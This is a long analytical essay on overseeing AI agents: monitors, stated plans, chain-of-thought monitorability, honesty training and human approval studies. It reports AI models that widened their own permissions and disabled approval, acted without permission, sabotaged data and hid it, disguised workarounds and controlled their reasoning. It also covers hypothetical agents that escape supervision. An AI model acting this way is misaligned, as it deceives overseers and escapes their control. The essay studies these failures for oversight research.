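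A monitor cannot overcome this by reading the log better. On pairs like these, the highest possible F1 would be 0.667, which a monitor gets by flagging every case. Jiao and Anderson's method would fail too, because the same text produces the same internal states in the monitor. Probes on the *agent's* own activity, such as those in OpenAI's system, could in principle find a difference that the log lacks, if the two agents represent their plans differently. It would still be difficult to tell what a piece of information inside a model does, as Okcu and colleagues found.

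The benchmarks are designed to avoid cases where a harmful plan leaves no clues. Sun and colleagues built every trajectory so that a sign of risk appeared before the irreversible step. In *PreAct-Bench*, the harmful trajectories contained no openly wrong act before the point where they were cut off, but their steps still fitted the hidden aim about twice as well as the steps in harmless trajectories did. People could therefore notice that the admissions committee kept making changes that favoured the same applicants. The results measure how well monitors find clues that exist, not how often a real agent with a harmful plan would leave any.

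If the two plans diverge later, a monitor that covers the new server could halt the session when the plan B agent tries to lock out the administrators, since nothing in a backup job requires that. It could also catch a later change of purpose, if someone is still monitoring the machine. In Sun and colleagues' terms, however, the first sign of risk and the irreversible step might be the same action. If the lockout takes effect at once, the monitor has no time to intervene, and the engineer would have needed to know about that step when the agent asked for the server.

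## When a disclosed plan can be believed

When the agent requests the server, the engineer can ask what it is for, what the agent will run there and what the agent will need next. An agent following plan A would describe a nightly backup, but an agent following plan B might give the same description. The engineer should therefore treat the answer as evidence, like the request itself. The answer helps only if harmful agents are less able than harmless ones to give one that passes checking.

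### What a stated plan is worth

The engineer who weighed the three requests together put the chance of a harmful plan at 21.4%, or odds of 27 to 99. Suppose the agent now explains that all three are for a backup. The engineer reads the script, compares the size of the server with the size of the data, and asks the data team whether they want a backup. To continue with invented numbers, say that true statements of harmless plans pass these checks 95% of the time and false statements pass 20% of the time. If the agent's statement passes, the odds become

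$$\frac{27}{99} \times \frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx \frac{5.7}{99}$$

The probability is now 5.4%. Refusing is the better choice only above 10%, so the engineer can approve. If the statement fails, the ratio is 0.80 to 0.05, and the probability rises to 81.4%. The result depends heavily on how often false statements pass.

| False statements that pass | Chance of a harmful plan after a pass | After a failure | Decision after a pass |
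|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 83.8% | Approve |
| 20% | 5.4% | 81.4% | Approve |
| 50% | 12.6% | 73.2% | Refuse |
| 95% | 21.4% | 21.4% | Refuse |

Once false statements pass more than about 39% of the time, a pass no longer justifies approval. If they pass as often as true ones, a pass is no evidence that a statement is true, however detailed it is.

A language model can write a convincing description of a backup whatever it plans to do, so the engineer learns very little from the wording alone. Reading the script is a better check but still a weak one, because an agent following plan B can write a working backup script and even run it every night. The engineer learns more by asking for something that an agent following plan B cannot easily give, such as agreement to use a server that has the company's approval software on it.

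Some agents with harmful plans may also admit them. If half the agents following plan B admitted it when asked, and 20% of the others' false statements passed the check, a passed statement would lower the risk to 2.8%. If the engineer had no useful check on the other half, the risk would be 12.0%, still too high to approve the action, so honesty training and checking work best together.

The engineer will find it hard to measure how often false statements pass the checks, because a lie that passes every check goes into the records as a true statement. The records therefore make the checks look better than they are. Researchers avoid this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and then asking about it, so they know which answers are false.

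### What the statement has to get right

A statement protects the engineer only if it is true, covers the agent's goal and later steps, and is specific enough to check. The agent must then do what the engineer approved, and report again if the plan changes.

A disclosed plan can be true and still mislead by leaving something out. An agent following plan B could say that the server will run the nightly backup, and make this true by running the backup alongside its own copy. Every check on the backup would pass. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two properties of a model's written reasoning that also apply to stated plans. *Legibility* is whether a person can read and follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. Both differ from *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects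 the reasoning the model actually used. The statement about the backup is legible but has poor coverage because it omits the agent's own copy.

A plan can leave out something important even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents safety tests of the model released in September 2026, describes a simulated task in which a user wanted an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra set up the helper, but without asking first, it also enabled every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off per-action approval. The plan "set up an hourly helper" would have been true, but it would not have mentioned these changes, so the user would have had no reason to object.

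The engineer can check a specific plan against later events. If the agent says it needs a server "for infrastructure", almost anything it does afterwards will fit. If it says the server will run one named script at 2 a.m., reach one storage account and shut down for good on 30 June, the engineer can check each claim, and any other activity on the machine is a reason to investigate. Even a true, complete and specific plan helps only if the engineer understands it, which depends on people as well as on the agent.

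An agent may execute something different from what the engineer approved, for example when a script changes after someone has read it. An agent that asks for permission may also act before getting it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) when it had received only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it recognised the messages as automated. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently with a real user.

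A plan that was complete when the agent stated it can also become outdated. If the company moves its backups elsewhere, the server no longer has its stated purpose, and the engineer needs to know what the agent will use it for next. Agents do not always volunteer such changes. Anthropic describes a test in which models worked on AI research they objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced data the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only after direct questions required it to attest to what it had done. Several other models also interfered without permission but said so. An engineer would do better to ask at set times whether the plan has changed than to wait for the agent to mention it.

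### How training can reward leaving things out

In *Adequate oversight*, Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, identified a reason to expect an agent's statements to be incomplete. If developers train an agent on its overseer's approval, and the overseer judges an action partly by the agent's account of it, training can reward the agent for leaving out awkward facts.

Suppose the planned backup server would be reachable from the open internet, which is convenient but risky. Engineers approve 60% of such requests when the agent mentions this and 95% when it does not. The agent earns 1 point for each approval. If engineers later discover one omission in ten and take away *L* points each time, leaving the fact out is worth

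$$0.95 - 0.1L$$

compared with 0.60 for mentioning it. Omission pays unless the penalty is more than 3.5 points. If engineers discover only one omission in 100, the penalty has to exceed 35 points. As with Saunders's penalties for plagiarism, the agent may also meet such rare penalties too seldom to learn from them.

Training strengthens whichever kind of statement earned more approval, which here was the shorter account. This can happen even if the agent has no harmful plan and no intention of deceiving anyone. Over many requests, the agent might learn to write statements that engineers like, which would make its statements about harmless and harmful plans look more alike. That would raise the pass rate for false statements, which the engineer's calculation depended on.

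Developers could score the statement separately from the request, so that an agent earned full marks for admitting that the server was exposed even if the engineer then refused the request. This would remove the direct reward for leaving such facts out. But the scorer has to know what the agent left out, and a scorer who could easily find that out would have less need of the statement. The approach is therefore most practical in training exercises where the developers already know the truth.

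### What an agent's written reasoning reveals

The agent's chain of thought might be more candid than its statement to the engineer, because the agent writes it to get the work done rather than for a reader. OpenAI began studying chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to catch reward hacking in programming tasks. Its researchers pointed out that a person cannot practically review 10,000 lines of complex code, but a second model can read the reasoning behind it.

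Researchers disagree about how accurate the reasoning must be. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that it need not be completely faithful, as long as the model can't do anything dangerous without putting the necessary reasoning into words that a monitor can read. It does little harm if the model adds irrelevant reasoning or does harmless work without writing anything down. On this view, if an agent had to plan a complicated escape step by step, the steps would appear in its text.

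This argument depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a model might do so. It may have a *propensity* to, as a habit from training, or it may do so out of *necessity*, because the task is too hard otherwise. Necessity is more dependable, since a habit can disappear with the next round of training. But it gives the engineer little protection here, because renting a server for a harmful purpose takes no more reasoning than renting one for a backup.

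The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* also objects that a task may require written reasoning without requiring any that looks harmful. A person plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the police will read, as long as it contains only train times and prices. Similarly, an agent following plan B might write at length about server sizes, storage costs and start-up scripts. This would be real reasoning that served the plan, but it would also be consistent with making a backup.

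To measure how much the text reveals, OpenAI used three kinds of test from Guan and colleagues (2025). In the first, researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In the second, they set problems with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, they measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and ask the monitor to predict it. A monitor's score rises both when it catches real cases and when it clears innocent ones.

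Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. According to OpenAI, this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap was much smaller among the longer ones, but some tests still showed a difference. In a set of health questions, the researchers added material to the prompt that changed Astra's answers, yet its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that material. In programming tasks that could not be done honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way past the restriction. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate.

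On the health questions, a monitor that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than it had with Sol, because Astra's final answers mentioned the added material more often. Those answers were sometimes more informative than Astra's chain of thought, so an overseer who could see only one of the two would not necessarily do better with the chain of thought. Across all the tests, however, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions.

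### Control over the reasoning, and training that affects it

A model that can control its chain of thought could in principle write whatever a reader wants to see there. OpenAI was reassured by evidence that models lacked this ability, which it published as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Astra's test results have since weakened that reassurance. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When its chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly.

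Following such an instruction doesn't mean that Astra disguises its reasoning unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the most worrying findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But an engineer who reads a chain of thought about backups now has less reason to assume the model could not have written it to mislead.

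OpenAI argues that Astra is nevertheless better behaved. On 54,218 internal programming tasks replayed in simulation, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI relies on chains of thought for key evidence of alignment even though it admits they have become less informative. The objection has some force, because the monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions, and a model that reveals less in its reasoning would get fewer flags for the same conduct. But this probably does not explain the whole difference, because serious misbehaviour in this test meant things like deleting cloud data or disabling monitoring, which often show in the actions themselves.

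Training that scores the chain of thought may make a model's reasoning less candid. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result, and training penalises it for writing this. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by no longer faking results or by no longer mentioning that it does. Developers who penalise incriminating thoughts therefore risk losing evidence of the behaviour without stopping it.

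OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally scored some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less informative, and it aims to avoid applying it. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer broadly agrees and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. This is one expert's estimate for those particular incidents, so it is weak evidence about the effects of heavier or longer scoring.

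Accidental scoring does not seem to explain why Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, because OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought was involved. As this control increased, Astra also got better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do this way may have become about ten times longer, though some of the test questions may have been in its training data.

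If greater capability is the cause, each better model will probably reveal less. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability is probably not the only cause, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested and OpenAI had reported only in March that reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control. The essay suggests that training data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models. It also points to *recurrent depth*, a design in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so does more computation before it writes anything. However, OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase in control.

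Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by the design for a different reason. They worried more about other companies than about Astra itself, because those companies might adopt the technique and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would matter a good deal to engineers who rely on an agent's chain of thought but have no say in how the model works inside.

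### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can also train a model to answer honestly when asked about its objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes would also lead it to admit serious misconduct. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short training examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In every example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, none of which mentioned a secret objective.

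The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Each combined an ordinary assignment from a user with a hidden objective in the model's instructions. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In another, it had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. It also had instructions to keep the hidden objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, and did the same in control runs where it had none.

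The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. After the training, the average score was 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of the control runs. When the researchers asked what the objective was, the trained model gave between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original gave none. They also gave the model an innocent cover story to offer if it let slip that it had another objective. On three of the four tasks, this did not change how much of the truth the model disclosed.

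An F1 of 0.98 with so few false admissions implies that the trained model admitted roughly 96% of its hidden objectives. If the data agent were equally honest and denied having any plan beyond the backup, the denial alone would lower the engineer's estimate of the risk from 21.4% to about 1%.

The data agent might not be as honest as this model, and Li and colleagues give the main reasons. They gave the model its objective in writing, so it only had to report what its instructions said. An objective learned in training may be harder to elicit, and a model may pursue one without being able to describe it. The pressure to conceal also came only from an instruction, so it is unclear whether the model became more honest or only less obedient. In a separate test where the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, its compliance with the developer fell from 72% to 61%.

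The training did not reduce the misconduct either. The model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and hid them from a monitor just as well, but it now admitted to them when asked. The researchers also asked their questions after the task, when the user's location had already been sent. An engineer deciding on a server needs the admission beforehand and would have to ask what the agent intends to do, which this experiment did not test.

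The model disclosed most when the questioning began with a multiple-choice question and gradually became open-ended. When the researchers skipped the multiple-choice question and asked openly what its secret objective was, it denied having one or refused to answer more often. Asking whether its conduct had been harmful worked less well than asking about hidden objectives, partly because overpriced flights are undesirable but not obviously harmful. An engineer who asks "Is this safe?" may therefore learn less than one who asks whether the server has any purpose the request doesn't mention.

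Some follow-up experiments suggest why the training worked. When the model learned to admit false answers that somebody else had supplied, but not to produce them itself, it later revealed no details of its hidden objectives. Li and colleagues also trained a version on hard questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly. Much of the benefit remained when it learned to call its answers true or false according to what it believed, but most of the benefit disappeared when it learned to do so according to the facts. This is a problem for developers who want to reward honest disclosure, because they can usually check the facts more easily than the model's beliefs.

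Another experiment casts some doubt on how far the method extends to objectives that come from training, but it is better evidence that its test models are fragile than that a robust hidden objective would stay hidden. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had been trained to have a hidden objective. Only 4 of 25 answers contained a confession, and all four described objectives the model did not have. But after the fine-tuning, the model followed its original objective 0% of the time, so it had nothing left to confess. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated material had much the same effect.

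Evidence from a wider range of settings is more encouraging about general honesty training. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of improving honesty on a collection of models that made statements they believed to be false. The methods that worked best were prompts that encouraged honesty, which a company can add at almost no cost, and fine-tuning on general examples of avoiding deception. Models also differ before any special training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, unmodified Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details of its hidden objectives, while GPT-4.1, also unmodified, revealed none.

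### When no single thought is harmful

Honesty training and written reasoning can reveal a harmful plan only if the agent has something to report. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it may not. In his argument, which he calls "deep deceptiveness", harmful conduct could come from a series of useful, innocent steps, none of which includes a thought about deceiving anyone.

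In his story, developers have trained an AI to drop any thought that leads towards deception. The AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory and notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. People reviewing the instructions cause the delays, but the AI cannot pursue that explanation, since thinking about the reviewers is an early step towards deceiving them. It can still conclude that delays are worth avoiding. When its reasoning keeps stalling, it restates the problem in abstract form, as it might for a strategy game, because this has worked on other hard problems. The reviewers are now just one element of an abstract problem, and a search finds a solution that avoids the delay and therefore the review.

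Soares argues that if deceiving the operators would help an AI reach its goals, an AI that is good at finding useful facts is always at risk of finding a way to use that fact. Deceptiveness is therefore not a property of particular thoughts that training can remove. Developers could train the AI to avoid obvious deception without much loss, but they could not train it to stop looking at problems from new angles, because much of its usefulness depends on that ability.

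The data agent could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its jobs keep stalling on the company's machines because the approval software is waiting for an engineer. The agent knows only that jobs on these machines are unreliable. It finds that jobs on outside servers don't stall, and asks to rent one "for more reliable backups". When asked whether it has any hidden purpose, it sincerely says no. Yet the server is attractive only because nobody supervises it. By the counterfactual test, the agent intends to have a machine that doesn't stall, which in this case is the same as a machine without approval software. As with the trolley, whether it intends to escape supervision depends on how the engineer describes the outcome.

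Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, commented on a draft of the argument. He thought most people working on honest AI want to train a system to report its internal workings faithfully, which is more ambitious than punishing deceptive behaviour. He also saw the story as a case of an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem researchers already knew about. He asked why the AI would use something as exotic as an abstract puzzle when something more mundane might work.

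Soares answered that he had met researchers at major companies who did seem to regard penalising deception as a workable plan. He argued that training a system to report on itself would face a similar difficulty, because honest reporting learned in simple cases might not keep up as the system became more capable. He thought the problem would be that the system did not care to report its workings, even if it understood them. He conceded that Xu's question about the puzzle was fair, and he had said from the start that the details of the story were unlikely.

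The results from Li and colleagues bear on this exchange without settling it. Honesty about school questions carried over to much longer and quite different tasks, but the model in those tasks had read its hidden objective in plain words. Soares is concerned with cases where no such statement of the objective exists, and the experiment did not test any.

Soares thinks the problem could be solved in two ways. One is to understand a system well enough to notice when harmless ways of thinking begin to combine to produce deception, which he considers far beyond penalising it. The other is to arrange things so that deceiving the operators would not actually help the system. A company can do a little of the latter by having engineers answer approval requests promptly. Jobs on supervised machines would then stall less, and the data agent would have less reason to prefer an unsupervised one.

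The engineer can also ask about facts that the agent can report without understanding its own motives. An agent that does not understand them would sincerely answer no to "Do you have a hidden purpose?", which would not help the engineer. The engineer can instead ask what software the server will run, who will be able to log in and why a company machine would be unsuitable. An honest agent would answer the last question by saying that jobs on company machines keep waiting for approval, and the engineer could then see what the agent had missed.

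## How well people judge requests, logs and plans

A true and complete plan protects the company only if the engineer reads it and notices what is wrong with it. In studies of approval prompts, records of an agent's work and plans, people missed many of the bad cases, sometimes even when everything they needed was on the screen.

### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen would help people catch both local violations, which are evident from the request itself, and cumulative ones like the invoice case. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and came after up to 12 earlier steps.

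The plainest interface showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The last, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. In the invoice case, it showed the user's restriction to summary totals, word for word, and highlighted the two relevant earlier steps. Text just above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

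| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the effect of organising those facts is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference to approvals. The ledger also saved about five seconds per decision, which adds up for someone who answers prompts all day.

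The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file whose contents have passed through several others. Missing information explains only some of the errors, because reviewers with the ledger also approved 7 of the 40 local violations, which they could have recognised from the request alone.

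For the data agent, a ledger could show that the server, the storage account and the key together allow a program to run with nobody logged in. This would be useful to an engineer, who might refuse for that reason alone. But the entry would be the same under both plans, because a ledger, like any log, cannot include the agent's later steps.

Half the requests in the study were harmful, which is far more than a working engineer would see. If the share were 1% and reviewers made errors at the same rates as with the ledger, about 95% of their refusals would block legitimate work. Engineers who found out how often their refusals were wrong would probably start refusing fewer requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

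### The monitor behind the ledger

In the study with volunteers, the researchers supplied correct statements of the consequences, but in real use software has to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every tool call and tracks which files the agent made from which others. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to produce it, even if the agent copied only part of what it read. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

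The monitor flagged 107 of 120 test cases with a violation, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless cases. The researchers then let it automatically block anything it flagged or marked "unknown". With blocking, an agent built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, down from 52. For an agent built on Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

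These results depend on good records and explicit instructions. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. When the monitor had no instructions, it caught 30 of the 80. Software can check an instruction such as "summary totals only", but if a company has never specified which machines its agent may use, the monitor has nothing to compare the server request with.

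### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts gradually stop paying close attention to them, a problem that Anthropic and others call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic counted how often users accept prompts, and also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment. The testers knew the study was about coding, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

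The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, because the testers refused only six that it allowed.

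Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. The comparison with the classifier also leaves out how many harmless commands it would have blocked. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue well and does not depend on that comparison.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve manually may do different work from those who use auto mode.

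In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers given the plainest prompt refused 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those they saw were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and met one bad command. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but the testers' situation is closer to that of an engineer at work.

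Practitioners describe the same decline in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where 33.6% admitted to becoming less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, he would read nothing and only test whether the result worked. Sensibly, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but a request for a standard server might not get that extra attention.

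Many users reduce the number of approval prompts by allowing whole classes of command. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules effectively let the agent run any code. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because it may learn from approvals given out of fatigue.

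Another possible remedy is to let people set careful rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

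Some participants decided on every action. Others decided only on the actions a model referred to them, which included all seven excess actions. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
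| A person approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model referred some actions to a person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment doesn't show why they approved more.

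The gap between setting rules and approving every action is statistically reliable, though Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, so the assignment was not fully random. The gap between setting rules and relying on the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some excess actions may also be welcome. Among people who decided everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. More worryingly, 35% of them let the assistant read private messages. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a company could not rely on its users to notice that their approvals protected them poorly.

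### Searching a long record for errors

Reviewing finished work avoids constant interruptions, but it gives the reviewer much more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people and the agent together produced wrong results in 16 of 31 completed attempts at three everyday tasks. One participant ordering pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

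The researchers next tried three ways of summarising the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. They found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

The final experiment tested a new interface that included this list, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four results with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the results were wrong.

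| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People worked faster and felt surer, but judging by the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting correct results. With only 12 participants, all the differences are uncertain, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The increase in misplaced confidence is the largest effect, though the lower end of its interval is barely above zero.

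The ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Ticks beside "backup script installed" and "storage connected" could similarly reassure an engineer about a server that also runs something else.

Reviewers can also work hard on the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the rate at which they found defects varied substantially. On the rented server, the engineer would naturally run the backup to see whether it works. It would work under plan B too, so the engineer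 would learn more by listing every other program on the machine.

### Plans that look reasonable

Users of Claude Code refuse plans far more often than single commands, but this doesn't show that they refuse the right ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans, using 248 participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model.

The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers divided participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action during execution. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

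Participants who could do neither trusted the sound plans 87% of the time and the flawed ones 86% of the time. Their trust was therefore almost unrelated to a plan's quality, even though the flawed plans all belonged to tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. One of these tasks required two currency transactions, which the plan combined in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out and failed the task. Of the participants who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

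He and colleagues counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan fell short of the top rating. This is a harsh measure, because the agent completed a credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite an imperfect plan, so people were not foolish to trust it. The currency task is better evidence of mistaken trust because its plan could not work.

Editing the plan helped a little when the plan was badly flawed, raising the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people's edits also made good plans worse. The average quality of the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor checking each action reliably improved the results.

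A good plan did not guarantee good execution either. For a trip to Japan, the agent wrote a sound plan but usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could correct individual actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. A company that approved plans instead of actions would give up this chance to catch mistakes. Approving only plans is still tempting. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

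All the flaws in this experiment were honest mistakes that the participants could have found by reading carefully. Engineers are unlikely to do better when an agent has chosen its plan to look convincing.

### Honest plans that people would regret approving

Engineers may approve a plan they will regret even if they read everything and the agent says nothing false and leaves nothing out on purpose. They can overlook an effect that they would care about as soon as someone mentioned it, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and didn't think about food. They may also judge a plan by whatever is easiest to measure, or defend it because they have already put months into the project.

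Training an agent on approval makes such mistakes more likely, because the training then favours whatever reviewers overrate. To take an invented figure, suppose that one possible plan in 1,000 has a serious flaw that engineers miss and that also makes the plan look better than any sound one. An agent that proposed plans at random would offer a flawed plan 0.1% of the time. If the agent drafted 1,000 plans and submitted the one that engineers would rate highest, the chance would be

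$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

An agent that searches for plans reviewers will approve could mislead them without intending to, because the search favors plans that exploit their blind spots. Christiano raised the same concern about agents that search widely for highly rated actions. Better honesty training would not remove the problem, since every sentence in such a plan could be true.

A plan can be bad even if the people concerned understood it and agreed to it, because agreement at one moment is only part of the evidence about what people value. Other evidence includes their later opinion, their ordinary behaviour and the judgement of others affected by the plan. A search for plans that win approval can find plans that people approve of more but that are worse by all these other standards.

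Some plans also leave important choices for later. The data agent might propose to rent a server, study the company's data for a month and then arrange storage in whatever way proves most reliable. This could be a complete and honest account, and asking for more detail would not help, because the agent has not yet decided what it will do after the study. The engineer who approves this plan approves a method of deciding. If the agent then concludes that the most reliable arrangement is 40 machines in six countries, the plan already allows it. The engineer can instead approve only the server and the study, and require a new request before the agent acts on its conclusions.

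Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the objection further, arguing that people cannot check the most important outputs of a very capable AI. Such an AI is valuable because it knows things that people don't, and can therefore find plans they could not have found. For the same reason, people cannot predict all the effects of carrying out those plans. If they could, the AI would not be much more capable than they are in that field.

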